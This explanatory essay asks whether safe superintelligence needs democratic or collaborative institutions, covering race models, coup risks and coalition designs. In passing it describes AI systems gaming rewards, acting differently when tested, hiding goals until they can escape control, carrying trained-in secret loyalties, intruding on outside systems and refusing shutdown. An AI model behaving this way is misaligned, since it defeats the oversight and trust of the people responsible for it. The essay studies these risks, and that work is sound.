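# Whether safe superintelligence requires democratic or collaborative institutions

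## What the question asks

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, from mathematics to political persuasion. Nobody has built it, but several leading companies say they aim to. Some writers think it can be built safely only through a joint effort of several states, or only under democratic control. Others think the outcome depends on whether anyone learns to make such a system do what its developers intend, whoever those developers are. Still others think existing companies and elected governments, despite their faults, are more likely to manage it well than untried institutions.

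### Superintelligence, the intelligence explosion and alignment

In most accounts, superintelligence comes after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans do. The research group Forethought uses a stricter definition than many in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), where an AGI must also do economically useful work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since shortened a good deal, and many researchers now expect AGI within a decade.

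AI could move quickly from AGI to superintelligence if there is an intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that occurs when AI does the work of improving AI. Developers already use AI systems to write code for the next generation of systems. If that generation does the work better, the one after it arrives sooner, and the cycle shortens again. Better AI may also speed up the design and manufacture of chips, while its commercial success draws in money for more of them. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in coding agents' role in AI engineering. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas take time to pass through procurement and production before they change anything.

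The speed of an intelligence explosion matters to the dispute over institutions because it determines how far ahead the leader gets. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the first project to reach superintelligence automates almost the whole economy, raises an army or disarms other military powers without bloodshed. The project would then have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the rest of the world. The author calls this speculative but sees no evidence that rules out a very fast explosion confined to a single project. If progress is slower, competitors catch up, lawmakers have time to respond through the ordinary process, and the case for special institutions is somewhat weaker.

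Technical alignment covers the methods for making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, developers reward a system for behaviour they want, but the reward is only a stand-in for what they care about, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect it. Good behaviour in training also doesn't show which goals a system has, because many different goals can produce the same behaviour there and different behaviour in conditions that training did not cover. Testing offers limited reassurance, since leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. These problems can arise without malice. Rendall and colleagues worry mainly about a system that harms people as a by-product of pursuing something else, for instance by consuming resources they need.

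Even perfect alignment would not settle whose intentions the system serves. Somebody has to choose its alignment target, which is the set of goals, rules or values that developers train it to follow. According to Forethought, the most obvious arrangement would give the governing board of the first successful project the final decision on the target and any later change to it. Who sits on that board and who can overrule it depends on institutional design, meaning the rules that determine who owns, directs, inspects and can stop AI development.

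### Who builds frontier AI

As of December 2026, a few private companies, most of them American, build the most capable AI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom knew of no frontier project under a national government or an international organisation when he wrote *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), though he said a secret one might exist. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) described the private sector as working with very little government oversight. Governments have intervened more since then, but their oversight remains partial.

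Chinese developers trail American ones by some months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the performance of leading models, found that every frontier model from 2023 to late 2025 came from the United States, and that Chinese models were behind by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. More recently, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported Mozilla's estimate of four months for models that anyone may download, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a gap of up to nine months. All these leads are short compared with the time states usually need to negotiate a treaty.

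In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, asked for outside authority over their own work. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either inside a project set up by major governments or under an agreed limit on how fast capabilities may grow each year. They also expected the world to need an international inspectorate similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. No such inspectorate exists yet. They wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds within which AI systems operate, but admitted that they did not know how to design a mechanism for this. They argued against trying to stop superintelligence altogether, because they thought this would take something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then.

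### Three dangers under one word

"Safe" can mean free from any of three dangers. The first is loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The second is a seizure of power, in which a person, company or state uses AI to rule without effective checks. Alignment does not prevent this, because the system may be doing exactly what its owner wants. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that an American project that kept a superintelligence fully under control would still threaten liberal democracy, because it would concentrate power to a degree that existing checks could hardly contain. The third is war or catastrophic misuse. A state might strike because it fears that a rival is about to gain an irreversible lead, or a small group might use AI to develop a biological weapon.

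Definitions of safety often cover only some of the relevant risks. In the draft treaty that Forethought attaches to its plan for an international project, "safe" means that developers have tested the models extensively to minimise loss of control, and that the models cannot help rogue actors carry out catastrophic plans. Models could meet that definition even if one member government turned the project against the others. The plan deals with that risk elsewhere, through voting rules and switches that let the founding members shut down the data centres.

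The distinction matters because an institution can reduce one danger while raising another. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a merger of all Western AGI development into a single project. Without Western competitors, the project would have less reason to skimp on safety work and more freedom to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, so the risk of losing control might fall. That gain is uncertain, since China might speed up in response. The merger would also leave no outsiders with the expertise to expose malpractice, and would remove the commercial pressure to sell the best systems to everyone else. A small group could more easily keep those systems to itself, or train them to be secretly loyal to particular people. The paper's best guess, made with little confidence, is that the merger would do more harm than good.

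In a coalition of democracies, several governments share control, so if one drifts towards authoritarianism the others can oppose it, which makes a seizure of power less likely. But countries outside the coalition may see it as the start of a world government. Forethought expects that prospect to make them more likely to steal the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so whoever copies them has the model), cut corners on safety to catch up, or launch military strikes. The author therefore wants the coalition to promise outsiders large benefits and credibly guarantee their sovereignty.

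Controlling compute, the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI, might keep dangerous models away from terrorists and reckless states, but it also gives whoever has that control a lot of power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says this creates a major risk of authoritarian rule. It leaves as an open research question how governments could centralise enough to enforce a long moratorium on AI development without becoming authoritarian.

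Spreading access widely does not solve the problem, because it is unclear who could monitor so many capable systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentration nor diffusion is automatically safe, and that much depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions. Anyone who recommends an institution as safer should therefore explain which danger it reduces and how it affects the others.

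### Democratic and collaborative are different things

Institutions are democratic if the people affected by decisions make them, or hold to account those who do, through elected governments or citizens chosen by lot. They are collaborative if parties that would otherwise compete work together to build the system or make decisions about it. The fullest form of collaboration is a joint project, in which several governments own and oversee a single AI development effort.

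An American government project could be democratic without being collaborative. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population, so by Bostrom's count such a project would exclude the other 95.8% from ownership and influence. The excluded share would be even larger if American voters lost effective control, and Bostrom does not take for granted that they would keep it. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and Harry Truman, Franklin Roosevelt's vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt's death.

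A coalition of democracies is collaborative, but mainly among allies. The Forethought plan names nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Its author concedes that this is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that replacing a single ruler with a body that represents a hundred million people widens representation by a factor of a hundred million, whereas going from hundreds of millions of people to all eight billion widens it only about tenfold. This argument has some force if the concern is how many moral outlooks are heard, but it does little to answer an Indian or a Nigerian who asks what right nine other countries have to decide.

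Collaboration can also bring in governments that are not democratic. The same plan encourages China to join as a non-founding member, and leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make Chinese membership more likely. Forethought rates a United Nations project as more legitimate and more likely to include China, but also as less feasible, more exposed to deadlock in the Security Council, and more generous to authoritarian states. Which of these considerations should prevail depends on which danger is the main concern. Someone who mainly fears war between the two leading AI powers will care more about China's participation than its form of government, while someone who mainly fears dictatorship may well rank them the other way round.

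### What "requires" can mean

The claim that a safe outcome (S) requires democratic or collaborative institutions (I) could mean that the institutions are necessary, so that P(S | not I) is close to zero. It could mean, more modestly, that they improve the odds, so that P(S | I) is greater than P(S | not I). Or it could mean that they are sufficient, so that P(S | I) is close to one.

Few people argue outright that safe superintelligence requires democratic or collaborative institutions. The closest position in public debate is a 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". This is a condition for permitting development, not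 a prediction about whether it would succeed, so a signatory could believe that some company might succeed without public consent and still hold that it should not be free to try. The wording also leaves open whether public consent needs a new institution or could come through ordinary elections.

Even fewer sources claim that democratic or collaborative institutions would be sufficient for safety. OpenAI was enthusiastic about outside authority in 2023, but it listed the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe as a separate need and called it an open research question. Bostrom holds that no governance structure can fully achieve all the goals people set for it, and that the choice is between imperfect options.

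Most authors who favour new institutions claim that these would make a good outcome more likely, not that they are necessary or sufficient for one. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, write only that such bodies "may have an important role", and they identify unsolved problems with each of the four they describe. An international standards body, for instance, might not keep up with the pace of AI, and a joint safety laboratory might draw researchers away from the companies where they would do more good. Critics often argue against the stronger claims instead. They object that institutions are unnecessary because a careful company could solve alignment on its own, or insufficient because no treaty can make a neural network obedient. Both objections could be correct and an institution could still improve the chances of a good outcome.

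That claim also depends on a comparison, and the answer can change with the alternative and with the institution's design. Forethought's researchers judged that merging Western projects would probably be harmful compared with having several competing ones. In a later plan, Forethought tentatively favored a project under several governments, after comparing it with an American government project, regulated private companies and a project under the United Nations. The claim could be true even if the institution itself made no difference. Governments that manage to set up a joint project probably already take the dangers seriously, and their caution might have protected everyone without the project. Defenders of an institution therefore have to show that it would change what developers and states do.

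## The case that competition makes development unsafe

The best-developed argument that new institutions would change what developers and states do starts from competition. Safety work takes time, researchers and compute that a developer could otherwise use to make its system more capable. A developer with no rivals can accept the delay. One with rivals close behind may lose the benefits of being first, so it cuts back a little on safety, its rivals do the same, and all of them end up taking risks that none would have taken alone. On this view, the character of the people in charge matters less than one might hope, because even careful people in a close race have reason to take these risks unless the competitors cooperate.

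In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom expected a "race dynamic" to develop if several projects were close to success and the first stood to gain a great deal, according to the reading guide *Superintelligence 28*. He argued that collaboration would reduce haste, allow more investment in safety, avoid violent conflict, make it easier to share ideas about controlling the system, and tend to spread the gains more equally. Spreading the gains also helps safety, because a developer who expects a decent share even after losing has less reason to take risks to win.

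### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses the argument as a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so every precaution lowers it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

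A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team values that outcome at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and let D be the leader's advantage in capability over the second team. The leader wants as much safety as it can get without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. If the leader chooses s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − D. Its expected payoff from doing so is about s − D, the probability that its own system works. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. It therefore holds back as long as

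s − D ≤ (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader picks the highest level that satisfies this, so s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of D = 0.2 and e = 1, the leader chooses s = 0.2, which means a 20% chance of safety and an 80% chance of disaster. If e = 0.4, the chance of safety rises to 50%, and once e falls to 0.2 the leader chooses total safety. If the top two teams are level, they take no precautions unless they are completely indifferent to who wins. The teams in the model are not reckless, and they take these risks knowing the exact odds.

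Enmity, e, measures only how much worse a rival's safe success is for a team than its own. A promise to share the proceeds reduces e. At e = 0.4, for example, the loser gets 60% as much as the winner. Agreeing to share before anyone has won therefore makes the race safer as well as fairer, provided that the second team believes the promise. If that team sees only a 50% chance that the winner will keep the promise, and expects nothing otherwise, it values the promised 60% at 30%. Then e is 0.7 and the chance of safety is about 29%.

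Armstrong and colleagues also recommend encouraging teams to merge, but the effect on safety depends on which teams do. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.4, and e = 1, so the leader chooses s = 0.2 and the chance of safety is 20%. If the top two merge without gaining capability, their lead over the remaining team is 0.6 and the chance of safety rises to 60%. If the second and third merge instead and together reach 0.9, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of safety falls to 10%. A joint project that included both the United States and China would resemble a merger of the top two. A project limited to the United States and its allies would leave out the main rival, and would help only if it widened the lead, removed a closer competitor or reduced enmity.

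The paper then asks what happens when capabilities vary at random between 0 and some maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters far more than skimping on safety. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each of n teams chooses s = μ/(en). A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). If everyone knows everything, the leader chooses D/e as before. In each case s cannot exceed 1. For e = 1 and μ = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

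| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

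Knowledge is dangerous in this model because a team that discovers a rival just ahead or just behind has the most to gain from cutting corners. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as knowing one's own capability or everyone's. Knowing everyone's capability is worse than knowing only one's own when enmity is high, but can be safer when enmity is low and skimping on safety gives a team a large advantage. This counts against the hope that openness between rivals will make a race safer. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can obstruct the trust rivals need to reach an agreement.

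### What later models change

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax both assumptions for a race between two states. How much a higher score improves a state's chance of winning now depends on how "decisive" the race is. In a perfectly decisive race, the result is again D/e. In an indecisive race, luck plays a large part, so skimping on safety does little to improve a state's chance of winning, and states keep their precautions.

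A race should therefore become more dangerous once the competitors can see how to win it. Emery-Xu and colleagues find this pattern in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 it was much clearer how to build a bomb. The United States spent heavily on the project, and later tested the bomb even though the physicist Edward Teller and his colleagues were still somewhat worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues also warned against hype about rapid progress in AI, because experts still thought human-level systems were decades away. Those estimates have since shortened, and few, if any, races could have a more decisive outcome than an intelligence explosion.

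The 2023 model also softens the finding about information. States that learn they are far apart may stop competing, while those that learn they are close may abandon caution. The second effect is larger only when the race is highly decisive. The paper's example of harmful secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed him. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. If Moscow had credibly shown how few it had, Washington might have built more slowly. In the space race, by contrast, the launch of Sputnik revealed a close competitor, and the first American satellite followed within four months. These cases hardly test the model, because they were chosen to fit it and because a missile build-up is a different danger from an accident during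 development.

Two further results strengthen the argument for cooperation. When the losing state can also cause a disaster, for example through its own tests, both states take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This case is closer to AI development, where several companies run powerful systems at once. And if democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, as the paper assumes, a democracy will be less careful when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because its voters cannot fully protect it from the pressure of a less careful rival.

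*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that a wider lead does not always mean more safety, contrary to the formula D/e, when states must decide whether to use a technology before they have learned to minimise its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is weak, that state refrains from using the risky technology unless it catches up. But if the rivals are very hostile and the state that is behind is fairly capable, it uses the technology even while behind, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. Trying to keep a hostile and capable competitor slightly behind could therefore increase the risk.

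They also find that safety research can lose some or all of its benefit when rivals are holding back from the riskiest technologies, because making those technologies safer tempts the rivals to go ahead. Better alignment techniques might similarly lead a government to deploy a system it would otherwise have withheld.

People behave somewhat like the states in these models, at least in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's last move, and risk appetite alone did not explain their choices. A player in a short game is a poor stand-in for a government with advisers and months to think. Still, the result is evidence that unsafe choices don't come only from people who underestimate the danger or enjoy risk.

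Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a bargain that might hold without an outside enforcer. The lagging state gives up one kind of technology, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries. Both comply because breaking the deal would leave them worse off. When the prize for winning is very large, however, this works only if the gap between the two states falls within a middle range, so the bargain may stop being possible as the gap changes.

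### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether rivals need an enforcer depends on what each would do if it could trust the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so even complete trust would not stop them. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, reject this picture of AI in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather share the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will take the hare.

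The stag stands for AI development slow enough to make safe, and the hare for the lead one company or country can gain by racing ahead alone. Landemore and Tang think there are two such hunts, one inside the other. Companies race each other at home while the United States races China, and American companies and officials use the foreign race as their main argument against binding rules at home. President Donald Trump made a version of this argument in September 2026, when his administration rejected calls for a slowdown. He said the United States led China and should stay ahead because "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

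Whether this really is a stag hunt can be worked out with the payoffs of the 2013 model. Suppose two equally capable states each choose between total safety ("pacing") and racing, and that e = 0.4. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins. The expected payoffs to a state are then:

| What the two states do | If racing ends safely 70% of the time | If racing ends safely 90% of the time |
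|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| It races, the other paces | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Both race | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| It paces, the other races | 0.42 | 0.54 |

With a 30% risk of disaster, a state that trusts its rival does best by pacing, and the game is a stag hunt. With a 10% risk, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes from one to the other when the chance that racing ends safely is 1 − e/2, where e measures how bad a state considers its rival's victory. In this example, that chance is 80%. A government that considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (e = 1) would race against even a trustworthy rival unless it put the risk of disaster above 50%. So Landemore and Tang are right only if the people in charge believe that racing is very dangerous or that losing would be tolerable.

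*The Manhattan Trap* argues that racing to build superintelligence is very dangerous. Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when humans are most likely to lose control of it. Someone who thinks the prize is enormous should therefore be less confident of surviving the attempt to win it. The paper concludes that states face a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint is both preferable and achievable. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise hold that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, adds that the fact that companies are hurrying does not prove that it serves their interests. These arguments will not restrain a government that does not believe loss of control is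 a real possibility.

In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to penalize racing enough to deter it, and it is hard to imagine who could do that to two nuclear powers. In a stag hunt, rivals need only be assured that the others will hold back. In the example with a 30% risk, a state should pace if it thinks its rival is at least 58% likely to do the same. Inspection can raise that confidence, and early warning of cheating reduces the harm from misplaced trust. Larger groups are harder to reassure because a single defector can undo the cooperation. If five rivals decide independently and each is 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

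According to Landemore and Tang, assurance requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI took a step towards verification in September 2026, when they pledged to give independent evaluators roughly the same access to their systems as employees have. But evaluators who are brought in by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang want a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to help set the pace of AI development.

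### What a race between states puts at risk

Rendall and colleagues identify three risks in a race between the United States and China: losing it, setting off a war, and losing control of the winner's AI. People who call for a race easily forget the risk of losing. At most one country can come first, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States.

Governments could go to war through miscalculation, because AI is harder to count than missiles and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so each side might think itself the stronger. A race would also encourage militaries to hand more decisions to machines, perhaps even decisions about nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" launch system is a precedent. If one side saw that the other's AI had entered an intelligence explosion, it might risk a nuclear war to avoid permanent inferiority. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt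 that either side would start a preventive war, since both have nuclear weapons and policymakers tend not to take superintelligence seriously. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. But groundless fears of a first strike can still make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

A race raises the risk of losing control because it leaves less time for alignment research, draws people and money away from it, and makes it harder for the two countries to work on it together. Secrecy also stifles public debate about the dangers. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. In the race model, such officials have a high e.

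Others conclude that the United States should race harder. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that a healthy lead would let the country use part of it for safety work when the time came. The formula D/e partly supports this, since a leader with a larger advantage can take more precautions. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might act to avoid being overtaken, that an American monopoly could put a dictator in power at home, and that the US government might not use the lead for safety at all. They say the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment while pursuing global dominance in AI. The United States may also have little lead to use, as Chinese developers are only months behind.

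*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces the broader case for racing to the belief that military superiority brings security. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski argued that a clear imbalance of power prevents war, because the stronger side does not need to fight and the weaker side does not dare to. The paper disputes the inference that a country therefore becomes safer by racing ahead without safety measures. Organski's argument does not cover weapons that their owner cannot control, which endanger the owner too.

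All this would matter less if China were not racing, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and actions do not obviously suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the claim that China is racing almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from the policies this claim supports. American policy has also been inconsistent. A government commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project in 2024, but the United States later allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

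This evidence is worth taking seriously, but it comes mostly from public behaviour, and a state racing in secret would have good reason to look relaxed. China could also change course. If American leaders keep announcing a race, Chinese leaders may feel they have to join it. Even if they never do, American companies are still racing each other.

Rendall and colleagues put some hope in joint safety research, which might succeed even if treaties fail. No state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has reason to share what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But shared safety techniques could also lead both sides to take more risks, through the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe.

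### Whether competition can reward safety

The main objection to this argument is that safety does not always hold a developer back. Customers do not want an AI agent that ignores instructions or breaks into other people's computers, and generals do not want weapons they cannot control. Work that makes a system more reliable also makes it easier to sell, so rivals may compete to be trusted as well as to be first. They can also match each other's safety promises, whereas a monopoly has no competitor to match. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and promised access for outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman matched the promise within hours.

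A small change to the 2013 model can account for this. If the score is c − ks, where k is the performance lost for each unit of safety, the leader's choice becomes s = D/(ke). With D = 0.2 and e = 1, halving k from 1 to 0.5 doubles the chance of safety from 20% to 40%. If safety does not reduce performance, the race to the bottom disappears. Armstrong and colleagues make a related suggestion, which is to steer research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

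Defenders of cooperation can reply that markets reward only the safety that buyers can see. An agent that botches routine work soon loses customers, but a system that behaves well until it has a chance to escape control keeps them, and its developer's tests may miss the problem too. The harm from a disaster would also fall mostly on people who had never bought the product, so its price would hardly reflect the risk. Commercial pressure has not even prevented some failures that customers can see. Hendrix reports that AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all intruded on outside systems in 2026, though competition may not have caused those intrusions, since a monopoly or a joint project could make the same mistakes.

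Some safety precautions also cost companies more than others. Making an agent follow instructions may bring in enough revenue to cover its cost, so companies will probably do a good deal of it without any new institution. Holding back a finished system for six months while researchers look for hidden goals earns nothing and gives rivals time to catch up. Few companies will do much of this unless they expect their rivals to wait as well.

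## The case that shared control prevents a seizure of power

Suppose rivals did wait, and researchers used the time to solve technical alignment. The risk of losing control would fall, but the danger of a seizure of power would grow, because an obedient superintelligence would design weapons, run surveillance and plan the campaign on its owner's orders. An unreliable system might ignore those orders, or its owner might be too afraid to give them. If the obedient system also gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, nobody else could reverse the result.

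Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, argues that "intent-aligned" AGI, which always tries to do what its operators want, would give them so much power that sooner or later someone would almost certainly abuse it catastrophically. He suggests that liberal democracies, if they allow AGI at all, should let it develop over generations into something that lives alongside people but is not under any operator's command. That would deprive a dictator of an obedient tool, but with the serious drawback that a system able to refuse a dictator's orders may also refuse to be switched off. Defenders of shared control usually prefer to keep the system obedient and divide the right to give it orders.

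### Why a coup might stop needing supporters

Rulers who want to abolish the limits on their power have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the troops obeyed half-heartedly, and lawmakers got inside and voted the decree down within hours.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection if it surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. A head of state or a general could replace reluctant people with machines loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into systems sold to the army, so that military robots pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few insiders could keep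 the strongest capabilities to themselves and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

A coup is only one way to seize power. Davidson told Wiblin (2025), in *how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, that private groups might also build their own armed forces, and that elected leaders might use AI to dismantle checks and balances from within. Any of these could also lead to a loss of control over AI because, as a reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out, plotters would have to trust AI systems with the work and could hardly ask other people to supervise them.

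Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and access for several parties to the strongest systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers. With these measures, more people would have to join a plot or fail to notice it for a seizure of power to succeed. Putting several governments in charge of one project has the same purpose.

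### How a project could become a world government

The fullest argument for sharing control among several governments is Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, which William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar also posted to a forum as *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026). It starts with a project that has built AGI and can align it. By default, the project's governing board makes the final decisions about what the AGI is aligned to, including where the written rules are unclear, so the board controls how the AGI behaves. Because the AGI helps build its successors, the board controls them too.

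An intelligence explosion follows, and the project soon has a superintelligence that gives it a decisive strategic advantage. It could use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from building one, and it could claim the resources of space for itself. The board might still give power back, for example by publishing the model weights or handing them to elected leaders, but nobody could compel it to. At that point the project is in effect a world government, although nobody set it up as one.

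How much power a lead gives a project depends on the speed, scale and concentration of progress. Speed makes a short lead matter more. If AI research makes ten years of progress in six months, a rival six months behind is effectively ten years behind. Scale matters because followers could catch up if progress soon levelled off. Concentration is how well the project can manage without outsiders. If it depends on other countries for chips or chip-making machines, they can bargain for a share of control.

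A private company is less likely to become a world government than a national project or a coalition of countries, because its own government can watch it, threaten it and take it over. A national project has no government above it, though other countries could threaten war or withhold essential components until it shares the weights. A coalition would be the hardest to stop because it would have more military power and fewer adversaries outside it, and might include the entire chip supply chain.

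### Who should control such a project

MacAskill and Hadshar nevertheless think the possibility of a world government strengthens the case for a coalition. They hold this view weakly and do not claim that a coalition is best overall.

MacAskill and Hadshar prefer governments to companies because corporate boards were not designed to wield political power and have not been tested at it. Either the chief executive or the company's governance structure would control a private AGI. In the second case, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it once the AGI was running. Even if the governance structure worked, the largest shareholders would be ruling everyone else. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever raised a similar worry in 2017, when they warned Elon Musk against a structure that would let him "become a dictator"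 if he chose to. MacAskill and Hadshar also expect governments to take over a successful private project, probably in haste and without allies.

One argument for sharing control among several governments is that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. In a simple model, each democracy's leader has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses. If a takeover needs n leaders to cooperate, and their inclinations are independent, the chance that all of them are willing is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16% for four leaders.

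Both assumptions are fragile. Suppose each country still has a 20% overall chance of authoritarians coming to power, but there is a 5% chance that a political wave brings them to power in all four at once. The risk of a takeover rises to about 5%, some thirty times higher than if the countries' risks were independent. One reader of the forum post doubted that the members' politics would stay separate, because voters might treat national elections as a way to influence the world government. The coalition might then become a single polity with a single point of failure. The other assumption concerns n, which counts only the governments whose help a takeover requires. If one member hosts the data centres and its soldiers guard them, n may be one, however many countries belong to the coalition.

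MacAskill and Hadshar would limit the coalition to democracies partly because a project open to every country is unlikely to be feasible. The United States would have to give up a great deal of power, and it might go ahead alone if pressed to do so. They add that most beings whose interests matter are future people, animals or digital minds, whom neither a coalition nor a global democracy would represent. This supports giving those interests some protection, but it hardly justifies leaving out billions of living people who could speak for themselves.

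Finally, they want the arrangement to be temporary, because designing a good world government is very hard and people could do it better after more thought, with help from AGI. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, also began under interim rules that its members had agreed to renegotiate. The proposal would also fix each country's voting power so that none could gain control by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps by adding digital citizens.

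An expiry date protects people only if the board still needs their agreement when that date comes. Intelsat's members could not overpower the rest of the world, but a board with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to renegotiate. Its members would therefore have to bind themselves in advance. They might train the system to stop obeying them after a certain date and require unanimity to change that instruction.

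### Counting representation in powers of ten

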